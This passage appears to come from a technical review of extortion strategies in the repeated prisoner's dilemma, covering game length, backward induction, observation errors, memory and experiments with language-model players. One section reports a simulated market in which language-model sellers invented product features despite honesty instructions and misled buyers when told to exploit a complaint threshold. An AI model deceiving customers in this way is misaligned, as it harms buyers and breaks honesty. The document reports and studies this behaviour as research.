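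The first term comes from the case where a target abandons mutual cooperation and defects from then on. Under an exact extortion relation, any change in the target's behaviour must change the extortioner's expected total by χ times as much as it changes the target's. The target's loss from defecting must therefore be large enough relative to the extortioner's. The extortioner makes the target's loss as large as possible by cooperating until the target defects and never again afterwards.

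At w = 0.6, steady mutual cooperation is worth an expected 5 points above P to each player, counting from the current round. If the target defects instead, it gains 4 points above P at once and nothing later, while the extortioner loses 1. The target is 1 point worse off and the extortioner 6 points worse off. Since the extortioner can't make this ratio any smaller, its extortion factor must be at least 6. The same calculation for other values of w gives

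smallest χ = (3 − w)/(4w − 2).

| w | Expected rounds | Target's loss from defecting | Extortioner's loss | Smallest χ | Target's average if it always cooperates | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | None | – | – |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1 | 6 | 6.00 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 1.83 | 2.33 | 3.44 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16 | 21 | 1.31 | 2.68 | 3.21 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 196 | 201 | 1.03 | 2.97 | 3.02 |

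The last two columns assume that the extortioner demands as little as it can. A mild demand leaves the target a large gain, which the extortioner can deliver only by cooperating in later rounds. When few later rounds are likely, it can keep the payoff relation exact only by leaving the target very little. An extortioner with a factor of 3 needs w to be at least 9/13 (about 0.69), which means an average of at least 3.25 rounds. With a factor of 1.1, it needs an average of at least about 27 rounds.

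These figures are averages over many matches. At w = 0.6, 40% of matches end after the opening round, in which a cooperating target earns nothing. Even a target that always cooperates earns only 1.25 points more per match than one that always defects. A naive learner would need many matches to notice such a small difference, so the harsh demands that remain possible in short games are also the hardest to teach it to accept.

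### Whether full cooperation remains the best reply

A target facing an exact extortioner has no reason to stop cooperating as the game gets shorter, as long as w is high enough for that extortioner to exist.

Let G be the target's average gain above P, and let v1 to v4 be the shares of CC, CD, DC and DD, with the extortioner's move first and early rounds counting for more. The extortioner's gain is χG. Only CD and DC make the two scores differ, so

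(χ − 1)G = 5(v3 − v2).

Adding their gains gives

(χ + 1)G = 4v1 + 3(v2 + v3).

Since the four shares add up to 1, these equations combine into

G = (10 − 5v2 − 10v4)/(3χ + 2).

The target defects only in the outcomes counted by v2 and v4, and both lower its gain, so its best reply is to cooperate in every round, including the first. The continuation probability w does not appear in the formula, so at a given extortion factor χ, full cooperation earns the target the same average payoff per round in a short game as in an endless one. A lower w changes only which values of χ the extortioner can enforce.

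The result is different if a developer uses the endless-game strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) in a game with a random end without adjusting its probabilities. Comparing the target's expected totals from cooperating and defecting after each outcome shows that full cooperation is the best reply only if w is at least about 0.893, or just over nine expected rounds. Below that, the target does better by defecting after mutual cooperation. The adjusted version with the same φ keeps the target cooperating down to w = 0.846, and a version with a larger φ does so down to 0.692.

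### When both players know the last round

Suppose both players know that round N is the last. Neither can later reward or punish what the other does in that round, so each earns more by defecting. Both can foresee this in round N − 1, and because cooperating then cannot change what happens in round N, they defect in round N − 1 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this result unravelling and the reasoning backward induction.

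When both agents know which round is last, extortion breaks down along with cooperation. An extortioner that is free to choose will defect in the last round whatever the target did before. The target then has no reason to cooperate in the round before that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the extortioner can never credibly promise to reward cooperation.

One reply to this argument is that a fixed program cannot change its strategy. A target that knows it faces the factor-3 extortioner (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) can find its best reply by working backwards from the last round. It should defect in the last round, and also in the round before, because the extra cooperation it could earn would last for only one more round. With three or more rounds left, cooperating is worth more than defecting, so in a 100-round game the target should cooperate for 98 rounds and defect in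 the last two. A known end thus reduces a committed extortioner's gain very little, but it removes the whole gain from a player that only threatens to extort and could change its mind.

Another reply is that players are rarely certain about each other. Suppose a player thinks there is a small chance, ε, that the other plays grim trigger, and otherwise expects the other to defect throughout. With n rounds left, the player can defect immediately or cooperate until the other defects or the last round arrives.

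If the other does play grim trigger, cooperating earns 2(n − 1) points more than defecting immediately. If the other always defects, cooperating once to find out costs 1 point. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile when

2(n − 1)ε ≥ 1 − ε, or ε ≥ 1/(2n − 1).

With ten rounds left, a chance of about 5% is enough. With 100 rounds left, half a percent is enough.

This kind of doubt also gives a flexible player a reason to act like a reciprocator, because doing so keeps the other player cooperating. The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson made this argument in 1982. It also applies to extortion, since a target that is unsure whether it faces a fixed extortion program may give in, and a flexible player can therefore gain by imitating the program until near the end. The target needs a stronger suspicion to give in than it would need to cooperate with a reciprocator,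 because full cooperation with a factor-3 extortioner gains it only 0.91 points a round instead of 2.

The unravelling argument also assumes that both players trust each other's reasoning at every step, which is demanding over 100 rounds. People do not follow the argument all the way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that human cooperation in such experiments declines gradually but is typically still 10% to 20% in the last round.

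### How exact extortion can be in N rounds

Even a committed extortioner cannot force an exact relation in a game with a fixed number of rounds. The telescoping sum behind the extortion relation leaves a remainder, the difference between the extortioner's opening chance of cooperating and its chance after the last round, which vanishes only in an endless game. After N rounds,

(X's average − P) − χ × (Y's average − P) = (final chance − opening chance)/(φN).

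The two chances differ by at most 1, so the relation holds to within 1/(φN). For the factor-3 extortioner with φ = 1/26, this margin is 2.6 points at N = 10, 0.26 points at N = 100 and 0.026 points at N = 1,000. The largest possible φ, 1/13, halves the margin. The extortionate program in Wang and colleagues' 500-round experiment used this value, which kept its error below 0.03 points.

The opening move determines which player benefits from the error. If the extortioner opens with defection, its opening chance of cooperating is 0, so the remainder cannot be negative and its expected gain is at least χ times the target's. If it opens with cooperation, the remainder cannot be positive, so it may get less than it demanded.

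The bound applies to expected averages, not to the result of a single match. The extortioner chooses its moves at random with the given probabilities, and this randomness affects the result much more than the remainder does. If a target always cooperates with the factor-3 extortioner for 100 rounds, the left side of the equation has a standard deviation of about 1 point. The relation therefore holds only roughly in any one match, and a target can't reliably work out the extortion factor from the final scores.

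### When the players know the end only roughly

Many real interactions end at a time that both sides can estimate but don't know exactly. Suppose a supplier's agent and a buyer's agent both know that their last round will be one of rounds 90 to 110, each equally likely. At round 90, the chance of another round is 20/21. It falls to 5/6 by round 105 and to 1/2 by round 109.

For most of the game, this looks like a random end with a high w, but both players know the game cannot go beyond round 110. If they reach that round, both defect, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 109, and cooperation unravels back to the first round as before. An uncertain end date therefore does not prevent unravelling if both players know the latest possible date.

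The argument is harder to apply when each agent has its own estimate of when the game will end. One may be sure that it will end by round 105, while the other thinks it could last until round 115. If neither knows the other's estimate, they have no shared last round to reason back from. Each must guess when the other will stop cooperating, and an agent that stops too early loses rounds of mutual cooperation. How early they stop depends on how far apart their estimates could be and on what each believes about the other's estimate. Doubt about whether the other agent is a reciprocator has a similar effect.

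An uncertain end matters less to a target that faces a committed extortioner, because the target only has to plan its own moves. In the example where the game ends between rounds 90 and 110, working backwards from round 110 shows that a target facing the factor-3 extortioner should cooperate fully through round 101. From round 102, it does better to defect after mutual cooperation. The game ends before round 102 in 12 of the 21 possible cases. If the target knew that the game would end in round 100, it would always defect in the last two rounds, so the extortioner benefits slightly from keeping the exact end uncertain.

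### Language models and the chance of another round

To test whether language models respond to these differences, researchers have varied what they tell the models about when a match will end. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments, six of which paired models from Google and OpenAI with ten standard strategies such as tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. They told the models the moves so far and the probability that the match would end after each round, and asked for a short explanation before each move. No match lasted more than 30 rounds.

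Each of these tournaments began with 24 players, two of each kind, and had five phases in which every player played every other player. After each phase, strategies with high average scores gained copies and those with low scores lost them.

| Chance of ending after each round | w | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 63% | 81% | 85% | 88% |
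| 25% | 0.75 | 47% | 80% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | – | – | 2% | 96% |

The figures are the share of moves in which each model cooperated. Both Gemini models cooperated less as the expected match became shorter. The largest change came at w = 0.25, well below the 0.5 needed to sustain steady cooperation. Exact extortion requires an extortion factor of at least 1.31 in the 10% tournaments and 2.25 in the 25% tournaments, and is impossible in the 75% tournament.

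GPT-4o mini cooperated about as often at 25% as at 10%, and even more at 75%. It never defected first in the 75% tournament, and it had disappeared by the third phase. The number of Gemini 2.5 Flash players grew from two to sixteen.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also counted how often the models mentioned the length of the game in a sample of their explanations. Two models coded the sample. Among the explanations from the 75% tournament on which the two agreed, Gemini mentioned the length in 146 of 148 and GPT-4o mini in three of ten. In the only sampled case where Gemini mentioned the length and still cooperated, it had miscalculated the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33. This suggests that its estimate influenced its move, although one example is not enough to establish that.

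The tournaments do not isolate the effect of the horizon. The researchers ran each one only once, and the models faced different mixtures of opponents as some strategies spread and others died out. GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate at 75% is also based on only 194 moves, because selection eliminated the model early.

### Language models and a stated last round

Players can behave differently in games of the same length depending on what they know about that length. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two copies of a model play a game of at most ten rounds. In each round, each copy chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The outcomes had the same ranking as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the prompt gave no numerical payoffs. In one condition, he told the models that the number of rounds was unknown, and in another that there were exactly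 ten.

Chupilkin ran 20 games per condition with each of four models. When the number of rounds was unknown, an attack occurred in 65% of games across the four models. The rate was 95% for GPT-5, 90% for Gemini, 75% for GPT-5 Mini and 0% for Anthropic's Sonnet. When the models knew there were ten rounds, every game with every model ended in an attack.

Most of the attacks came at the start. In the ten-round condition, 60 of the 80 games ended in the first round and one in the tenth. Some models explained their choice by reasoning backwards from the last round, as in the unravelling argument. Such explanations made up 27% of the total, compared with 1% when the number of rounds was unknown.

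This game protected cooperation less than the repeated prisoner's dilemma does. An attack ended the game, so a model could not punish an attacker in later rounds, and neither tit-for-tat nor extortion could work.

Whether unravelling should occur also depends on the size of the payoffs, not just their ranking. Suppose an attack ends the game, with no further payoffs, and both players will attack in the last round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, attacking one round early earns 5, while waiting earns 3 + 1 = 4. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the ranking is the same, but attacking early earns 4 and waiting earns 3 + 2 = 5. The models that attacked at once applied the standard argument to a game in which it might not have held.

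Other models cooperated until shortly before a stated end. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compared 25 models in ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and more than 54% of the time through round nine, then never in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation also fell to zero in the last round. Another group of models still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, and their explanations cited fairness and mutual benefit. The results do not show whether these models chose not to exploit the last round or did not apply backward induction.

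Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour resembles the best reply to a committed partner more than unravelling. It took the available gain when no punishment could follow, but it did not abandon cooperation from the start.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a Cournot game, in which two Gemini Pro agents chose how much to produce. Each would produce 5 units if it maximised its own profit in a single round, and 3.75 if they maximised their joint profit. The agents reached 3.75 by the fifth round of one run. In a test of the endgame, one agent raised its output to 4.5 in round nine, and output in round ten reached 5.25, the most profitable reply to 4.5.

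Yao and colleagues also report that the agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play when the prompt did not mention the number of rounds. They give no cooperation rates, and their results come from a few illustrative runs, so the experiment shows that this pattern can occur but not how often.

Smaller models may not reason backwards from the last round at all. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models in a game where players contribute tokens. A model with 32 billion parameters contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave a probability of continuing than when it stated a fixed number of rounds. But when the prompt identified the last round, the model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is) tested. It seems to have recognised the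 type of game without working out what the last round implied.

### A hidden end and a corrected benchmark

Models can also play without any information about when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) examined 400 repeated prisoner's dilemma games among seven models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models could exchange messages, and the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt showed the current round number and gave no information about how many rounds would follow.

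The models cooperated in 94.5% of valid responses in the first two rounds, 89.4% in rounds nine and ten, and 89.5% in rounds eleven to fifteen. They had no last round to anticipate, and their cooperation did not drop at the end.

The first version of the study described the length as random, between 7 and 15 rounds, with an upper limit that the players knew. The end would then have been roughly known, and cooperation could unravel backward from round 15. The first version therefore compared the models with a standard of constant defection and treated their cooperation as a departure from equilibrium. In the corrected version, Pechon-Elkins and Chun explain that every game had the same hidden length, so this standard does not apply.

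They also corrected an error that had made cooperation appear to fall over time. The software limited each response to 1,024 tokens, the units of text a model produces. Some models used up this limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as defection. This happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. With these moves included, cooperation seemed to decline to 76%, which a reader could easily have mistaken for a response to a known end approaching.

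## What misread and mistaken moves change

The extortion relation assumes that each player makes the move it intended and sees exactly what the other did. Both assumptions may fail for agents in use. A pricing program can read a rival's price from an out-of-date page or fail to send an intended order. Even rare errors of this kind break up cooperation between strict reciprocators and make exact extortion impossible.

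### Slips and misreadings

A player makes an execution error when it plays a move it didn't intend, and an observation error when it misreads the other player's move.

The effect of an error also depends on who knows about it. Both players see a mistaken defection, but only the player who made it knows it was unintended. That player can accept one round of punishment without retaliating, and cooperation then resumes. If both can see the cause, as with a public notice of an outage, the other player has no need to punish.

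After a misreading, neither player knows that a move was misread. Suppose both cooperate, but Y reads X's move as a defection. Y defects in reply, and X sees this as unprovoked. Each now has a record in which the other defected first, so neither sees a reason to make amends.

Economists call this situation private monitoring, and it is hard to analyse because the players no longer share a history. One way to avoid this problem is to look for belief-free equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the other player has observed. According to *Achieving Sustainable Cooperation in Generalized Prisoner's Dilemma with Observation Errors*, earlier uses of this method sustained cooperation only in ideal situations.

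### How rare slips cost tit-for-tat a quarter of its score

Suppose two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move by mistake in 1% of rounds. They cooperate for about 50 rounds on average before one defects by accident. The other copies the defection, and they take turns defecting until the next mistake. That mistake is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or start mutual defection, which lasts until another mistake sets them alternating again.

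In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four outcomes, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points instead of 3. Rarer slips do not raise this average, because they make every phase last longer but leave the shares the same. Misreadings lower the average by the same amount, because a player that copies what it sees makes the wrong move after every misreading.

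A player can limit the damage by forgiving some defections. For example, it can always cooperate after the other player cooperates, and cooperate with probability g after the other defects. Two such players can return from alternating or mutual defection to mutual cooperation without another mistake.

Too much forgiveness invites exploitation. An opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 when it defects and an average of 3g when it cooperates, because the forgiving player has just seen a defection. Steady cooperation earns at least as much only if

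(5 + 3g)/2 ≤ 3, or g ≤ 1/3.

Constant defection earns 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g, which is no more than 3 if g is at most 1/2. Alternation sets the stricter limit on forgiveness, which is 1/3 in an endless game. If the game instead continues with probability w after each round, the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3w), which is about 26% at w = 0.9 and zero at w = 2/3.

Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover from a mistake without relying on forgiveness. If one defects by mistake, it earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. The table compares pairs of identical players in a long game.

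| Strategy of both players | Average with 1% slips | Average with 5% slips |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Tit-for-tat, forgiving 10% of defections | 2.91 | 2.67 |
| Tit-for-tat, forgiving a third of defections | 2.97 | 2.86 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.78 |

When errors are rare, even a little forgiveness recovers most of the loss. Win-stay, lose-shift does almost as well, but with these payoffs it barely resists constant defection. In an endless game, a constant defector averages exactly 3 against it, the same as a steady cooperator. If the game ends at random, the 5 that the defector earns in the first round counts for more, so constant defection scores higher than cooperation.

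### Why an extortioner cannot afford to misread

An exact extortioner holds a constant defector at P by never cooperating after mutual defection. If it sometimes misreads moves, it cannot keep to this rule.

Let η be the chance that the extortioner misreads the other's move in any round. After a real round of mutual defection, it usually sees DD and cooperates with probability p4. But with probability η it sees DC, as if the target had cooperated, and cooperates with probability p3. Its actual chances of cooperating are therefore

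after DD: (1 − η)p4 + ηp3
after DC: (1 − η)p3 + ηp4.

Extortion requires the first of these chances to be 0, which is possible only if p3 and p4 are both 0. The second chance is then also 0, so the extortioner never rewards a target that cooperates first. But the extortion relation requires the second chance to be φ(χ + 4), which is more than 0. No choice of p3 and p4 meets both requirements, however small η is.

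When the factor-3 extortion strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) misreads 5% of moves, it averages 0.97 points a round against a player that always defects, while the defector averages 1.11. Against a player that always cooperates, it averages 3.80 and the cooperator averages 1.80. The errors help the defector because the extortioner sometimes mistakes defection for cooperation, and they hurt the cooperator because it also makes the opposite mistake. A target now gains only 0.69 points a round by always cooperating instead of always defecting, compared with 0.91 when the extortioner sees every move correctly, so a naive learner has less incentive to cooperate.

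### The weaker terms that survive

*Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) studies ZD strategies in an endless game in which players sometimes misread each other's moves. A player's payoff in each round depends on its own move and on what it observed, so it cannot use its points to check whether it read the other player's move correctly. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used here are averages over correct and mistaken readings.

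Hao and colleagues proved that extortion measured from P, which they call strong extortion, does not exist at any level of noise in this model. A player can still enforce a straight-line relation from a higher baseline, κ:

(X's average − κ) = χ × (Y's average − κ).

They call this weak extortion. Each extra point for the target still brings the controlling player χ extra points, and the target still does best by cooperating fully. But when both players earn less than κ, the controlling player falls further below it, so the target can finish ahead.

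Later formulas in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose, 2021) give the range of possible baselines. For a factor of 3 in an endless game, the lowest is 1 + 3.5η/(1 − 2η). The table assumes that the controlling player, X, uses this baseline.

| Moves X misreads | Lowest baseline | Averages if target always cooperates (X / target) | Averages if target always defects (X / target) |
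|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 3.73 / 1.91 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 1% | 1.04 | 3.71 / 1.93 | 0.99 / 1.02 |
| 5% | 1.19 | 3.66 / 2.02 | 0.97 / 1.12 |
| 10% | 1.44 | 3.57 / 2.15 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
| 16.7% | 1.88 | 3.41 / 2.39 | 0.87 / 1.54 |

At error rates above 16.7%, no strategy can enforce an extortion factor of 3. Below that, an extortioner that allows for its own errors loses surprisingly little, though it can no longer guarantee that no opponent will outscore it. At a 5% error rate, it still earns 3.66 points a round from a full cooperator, and the target still gains about 0.90 points a round by cooperating instead of defecting.

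Slips have a similar effect. A player that slips in 5% of rounds cooperates at least 5% of the time after mutual defection, whatever it intends. For a factor of 3, the same equations give a lowest baseline of about 1.32, somewhat worse than for misreadings at the same rate.

Only the controlling player's errors affect whether the payoff relation holds, because it holds whatever the target does, even by mistake. An agent with accurate records of both sides' moves and payoffs can therefore impose its terms on one that often misreads moves.

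### Noise and a random end together

Mamiya and Ichinose (2020), in *Zero-determinant strategies under observation errors in repeated games*, combined misreadings with a random end and showed that some ZD strategies still exist. Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose then derived the exact limits. With the standard payoffs, a ZD strategy that ties the two scores together needs η below 2/7, about 28.6%, and w above

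2/(4 − 7η).

Without errors this is the familiar threshold of 1/2. The smallest extortion factor also rises:

smallest χ = 1 + 5(1 − w + 2wη)/[w(2 − 7η) − 2(1 − w)].

| Moves misread | w must exceed | Smallest χ in an endless game | Smallest χ at w = 0.9 | Averages a player can impose on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.00 to 3.00 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 1.01 to 2.98 |
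| 5% | 0.55 | 1.30 | 1.74 | 1.06 to 2.89 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 1.77 | 2.44 | 1.13 to 2.75 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 4.33 | 7.76 | 1.33 to 2.33 |

The last column refers to strategies that fix the other player's average payoff. The range narrows because the controlling player's responses to cooperation and defection differ less.

Like short games, noise rules out mild demands and leaves only harsh ones. Tit-for-tat no longer guarantees equal payoffs, even in an endless game. If it misreads 5% of moves, it averages 0.95 against a constant defector, who averages 1.20. Exact generous strategies also become impossible, because they must always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and a player that misreads moves cannot do this and still respond to real defections. Mamiya and colleagues show that the baseline must lie strictly between P and R whenever players misread moves.

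When players can misread moves or make them by mistake, it is an open question whether a learning target always ends up cooperating fully. Miyagawa and colleagues' proof that it does covers games that end at a random time but assumes that nobody makes errors. With errors, full cooperation may still be the target's best reply, but the target also has to learn this from noisier results.

### When the other player's payoff is hidden

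An extortioner can see every move correctly and still not know what the outcome is worth to the target. In *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, Liu, Wang and Wu (2026) model players who each hold a private attitude favouring either cooperation or defection. A player incurs an internal penalty of ε1 when it cooperates while favouring defection, and ε2 when it defects while favouring cooperation. Its attitude can change from round to round, depending on its previous attitude and both players' moves.

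Liu and colleagues prove that ZD strategies do not exist when these costs are present. After mutual defection, for example, the target earns 1 if it favours defection and 1 − ε2 if it favours cooperation, but the extortioner sees the same moves in both cases. Because it cannot adjust its response to this difference, it cannot maintain an exact linear relationship between the two players' payoffs.

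A player can still enforce an inequality if ε1 and ε2 differ by enough and its strategy meets a condition on its probabilities. It can then keep some weighted combination of the two payoffs always above or always below zero. Liu and colleagues call these strategies positive and negative determinant strategies. They can guarantee a player a higher payoff than its opponent's, or keep the opponent's payoff below a chosen ceiling. An inequality gives the player less control over the opponent's learning, however, because it doesn't guarantee the player a fixed multiple of every gain the opponent makes.

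Internal penalties can also change whether a target gives in. Against a factor-3 extortioner, a target that loses more than 0.91 points each time it cooperates against its own attitude does better by defecting throughout. A target that is penalized for defecting has more reason to give in. These penalties are assumed here, and whether anything in a language model corresponds to them is a separate empirical question.

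### Defection disguised as error

A player that allows for errors also lets opponents pass off deliberate defections as mistakes. If it forgives half of all defections, for example, an opponent that alternates between defection and cooperation averages 3.25 points per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

A more careful player might count defections and retaliate only when it sees more than errors would explain. If the target misreads 5% of moves, it should see about one apparent defection in 20 rounds from a partner that always cooperates. A factor-3 extortioner defects in about 36% of rounds against a target that always cooperates, so the target would see seven or eight. Large demands are therefore easy to distinguish from errors.

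Small demands are much harder to detect. With a factor of 1.1, a standard extortioner defects in less than 4% of rounds against a full cooperator. The target would expect to see 1.7 defections in 20 rounds instead of one, and would need well over a hundred rounds to tell the difference with any confidence. But this extortioner earns only about 0.08 points a round more than a fair player. Noise therefore hides extortion only when the gain is small, though small gains could add up over many partners.

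The target has less to gain than the extortioner from passing off a deliberate defection as a mistake, because a fixed extortioner responds to deliberate and accidental defections in the same way. The target benefits instead from the extortioner's errors, which raise the payoff the target can secure by always defecting.

Disguising deliberate defections as mistakes is more useful against an extortioner that adapts and makes allowances for error. But a target that wants a fairer offer needs the extortioner to see that its refusal is deliberate, and in a noisy game it has to refuse for longer to make that clear. The extortioner has the same difficulty showing that it has lowered its demand. Noise therefore helps either player cheat a little, but makes it harder for them to threaten each other or agree on new terms.

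### A marketplace that sees only complaints

Online platforms face a version of this problem with their sellers. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which language models wrote product listings and competed for buyers. The models often invented attractive features, even when instructed to be honest. Under competitive pressure, fabrication rates with the original instruction ranged from 63% to 80%.

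The platform never learns which claims are true. It sees only the complaint rate, D, which combines real harm with mistakes:

D = (chance that a misled buyer complains) × H + (chance that a satisfied buyer complains) × (1 − H) + random noise.

Here H is the harm a seller does, which depends on how much it fabricates and how many buyers its reputation attracts. The signal is also biased, because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain less often when those sellers mislead them.

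Yang and colleagues' rule, called CARP, lowers a seller's reputation, r, by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The penalty applies only to complaints above the threshold τ, which is set at the rate an honest seller would receive anyway, plus a margin. In the simulation, τ was about 7.5% and the false-complaint rate was 5%. The term 1 + λr offsets the bias in favour of trusted sellers. With λ at about 3.6, the same excess of complaints brings a penalty 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with a reputation of zero. The platform chooses c, the overall strength of the penalty. Reputation recovers gradually, and sellers with lower reputations make fewer sales.

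| Penalty rule | Sales kept by an honest seller |
|---|---|
| CARP | 100% |
| CARP without the threshold | 89% |
| Constant penalty for every complaint | 91% |
| Three established reputation and detection methods | 96% each |

CARP also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models tested: Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. This comparison used 30 competing sellers over five rounds and was repeated across 30 versions of the market.

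The penalty alone hardly changed how much the models fabricated. It protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest sellers' sales. Fabrication fell sharply only when the software also sent a model a short note after its score dropped. The note reminded the model to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what it had changed, but did not mention honesty. When the reminder stayed in place for the rest of the run, the fabrication rate fell by about 60 percentage points for each of the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A generic note sent at the same times had almost no effect. Extortion also depends on the target linking its losses to its own earlier moves, which these models rarely did without help.

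A seller can try to hide lies within the margin that the platform forgives. If m is the margin as a share of the false-complaint rate, the most it can fabricate without a penalty is

m × false-complaint rate ÷ (detection rate − false-complaint rate).

Yang and colleagues calculated that a perfectly rational seller doing this would mislead only 2.3% of buyers in the basic setup, and 12.5% if false complaints became four times as common. Language models told to exploit the margin fabricated 47% to 77% of the claims they added, lost their reputation, and misled 24% to 35% of buyers, far more than the rational seller would have.

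These figures come from a simulation in which sellers did not collude and buyers did not learn. Yang and colleagues also had to assume how quickly scrutiny declines as reputation rises, because a platform cannot measure this from complaints alone. Their penalty stops working when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones, because the platform then cannot tell a lie from a mistake.

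## How much each side remembers

An agent with a long record of a game can count how often the other player defected, and after which moves. Press and Dyson proved that the longer record is no advantage against an extortioner with a fixed memory-one strategy, which looks only at the last round. For any long-memory strategy, some memory-one strategy gives both players the same average results against that extortioner.

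### Why the shorter memory sets the terms

Suppose X has a memory-one strategy and Y keeps a long record. In the rounds that follow mutual cooperation, Y may cooperate in some and defect in others, depending on what happened earlier. X ignores everything before the last round, so it cooperates with probability p1 in all of them. If Y cooperates in 60% of these rounds, a player that ignored its record and cooperated with probability 0.6 after mutual cooperation would produce the same mix of next outcomes. The same replacement works after the other three outcomes, so each outcome keeps its long-run share and both players keep their scores.

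A player that repeats the cycle cooperate, cooperate, defect must remember two rounds, because its next move after cooperating depends on whether it also cooperated in the round before. Against the factor-3 extortioner (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), it averages 1.68 points per round and the extortioner averages 3.05. The cycling player cooperates after 38% of the rounds of mutual cooperation, after 56% of the rounds in which the extortioner exploited it, and after every round in which it defected. A memory-one player that cooperates with these probabilities also averages 1.68 against the same extortioner.

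Press and Dyson concluded that the player with the shorter memory in effect sets the rules. A target cannot escape fixed terms by using more of the game's history. Against this extortioner, no strategy of any memory length earns more than the 1.91 points that full cooperation earns.

### Opponents that are unknown or that change

The proof fixes X's strategy before finding a replacement for Y's, so the replacement depends on X. When the player with the three-round cycle meets tit-for-tat, it never cooperates after mutual cooperation and always cooperates after being exploited. The memory-one player that matched it against the extortioner would behave differently. One long-memory strategy can therefore replace many memory-one strategies, which helps a player that does not know whom it will meet.

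Suppose a target may face either a player that always defects or the factor-3 extortioner, which opens with defection. In the long run, the target can average at most 1 point against the defector and 1.91 against the extortioner. A memory-one target cannot achieve both. To earn 1.91, it must start cooperating and then continue even after the extortioner exploits it. The same rule makes it cooperate forever with the defector and average 0 points.

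A target with a longer memory can cooperate for 20 rounds and then defect for good if the other player has not cooperated once. Against a player that always defects, it loses 20 points and then averages 1 point per round. The extortioner has a 7/26 chance of cooperating after each offer of cooperation, so the chance that it never cooperates in those 20 rounds is about 0.3%.

Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, studied the best replies to memory-one players and found that these are often not extortionate. They also found that memory-one players do worse against several opponents, and that optimised strategies with longer memory can outperform memory-one strategies.

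The proof also fails if X changes its rule during the game. For example, an extortioner that lowers its demand after 30 consecutive refusals must remember those refusals, so its strategy is no longer memory-one. A target can then get better terms by defecting 30 times in a row, but may not get them by spreading the same number of defections across the game. A memory-one target cannot reliably plan such a run, because it does not know how long it has been refusing.

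### Measuring extortion from observed moves

A target has to recognise an extortioner before it can choose between giving in and resisting. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, developed a way to identify one from a record of play. They estimate p1 to p4 by counting how often a player cooperated after each of the four outcomes. The same four probabilities define the memory-one replacement in Press and Dyson's proof, so the method works for players with any length of memory.

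With the standard payoffs, a strategy is extortionate when

p1 = [2(p2 + p3) + 1]/3, p4 = 0 and p2 + p3 < 1.

Measured frequencies almost never satisfy the first equation exactly. In an example from Knight and colleagues, a factor-2 extortioner with probabilities (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) plays 20 rounds against an opponent who alternates between cooperation and defection. It cooperates after both rounds of mutual cooperation, 1 of the 5 rounds in which the opponent exploited it, 3 of the 8 in which it exploited the opponent, and none of the 4 rounds of mutual defection. The equation requires p1 to be 0.72, but the measured value is 1.

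Knight and colleagues therefore look for the payoff relation that best fits the four frequencies. The calculation gives an estimate of the extortion factor χ and the sum of the squared errors that remain. For the 20 rounds in the example, the estimate is 1.94, already close to the true factor of 2, and the sum of squared errors is 0.04.

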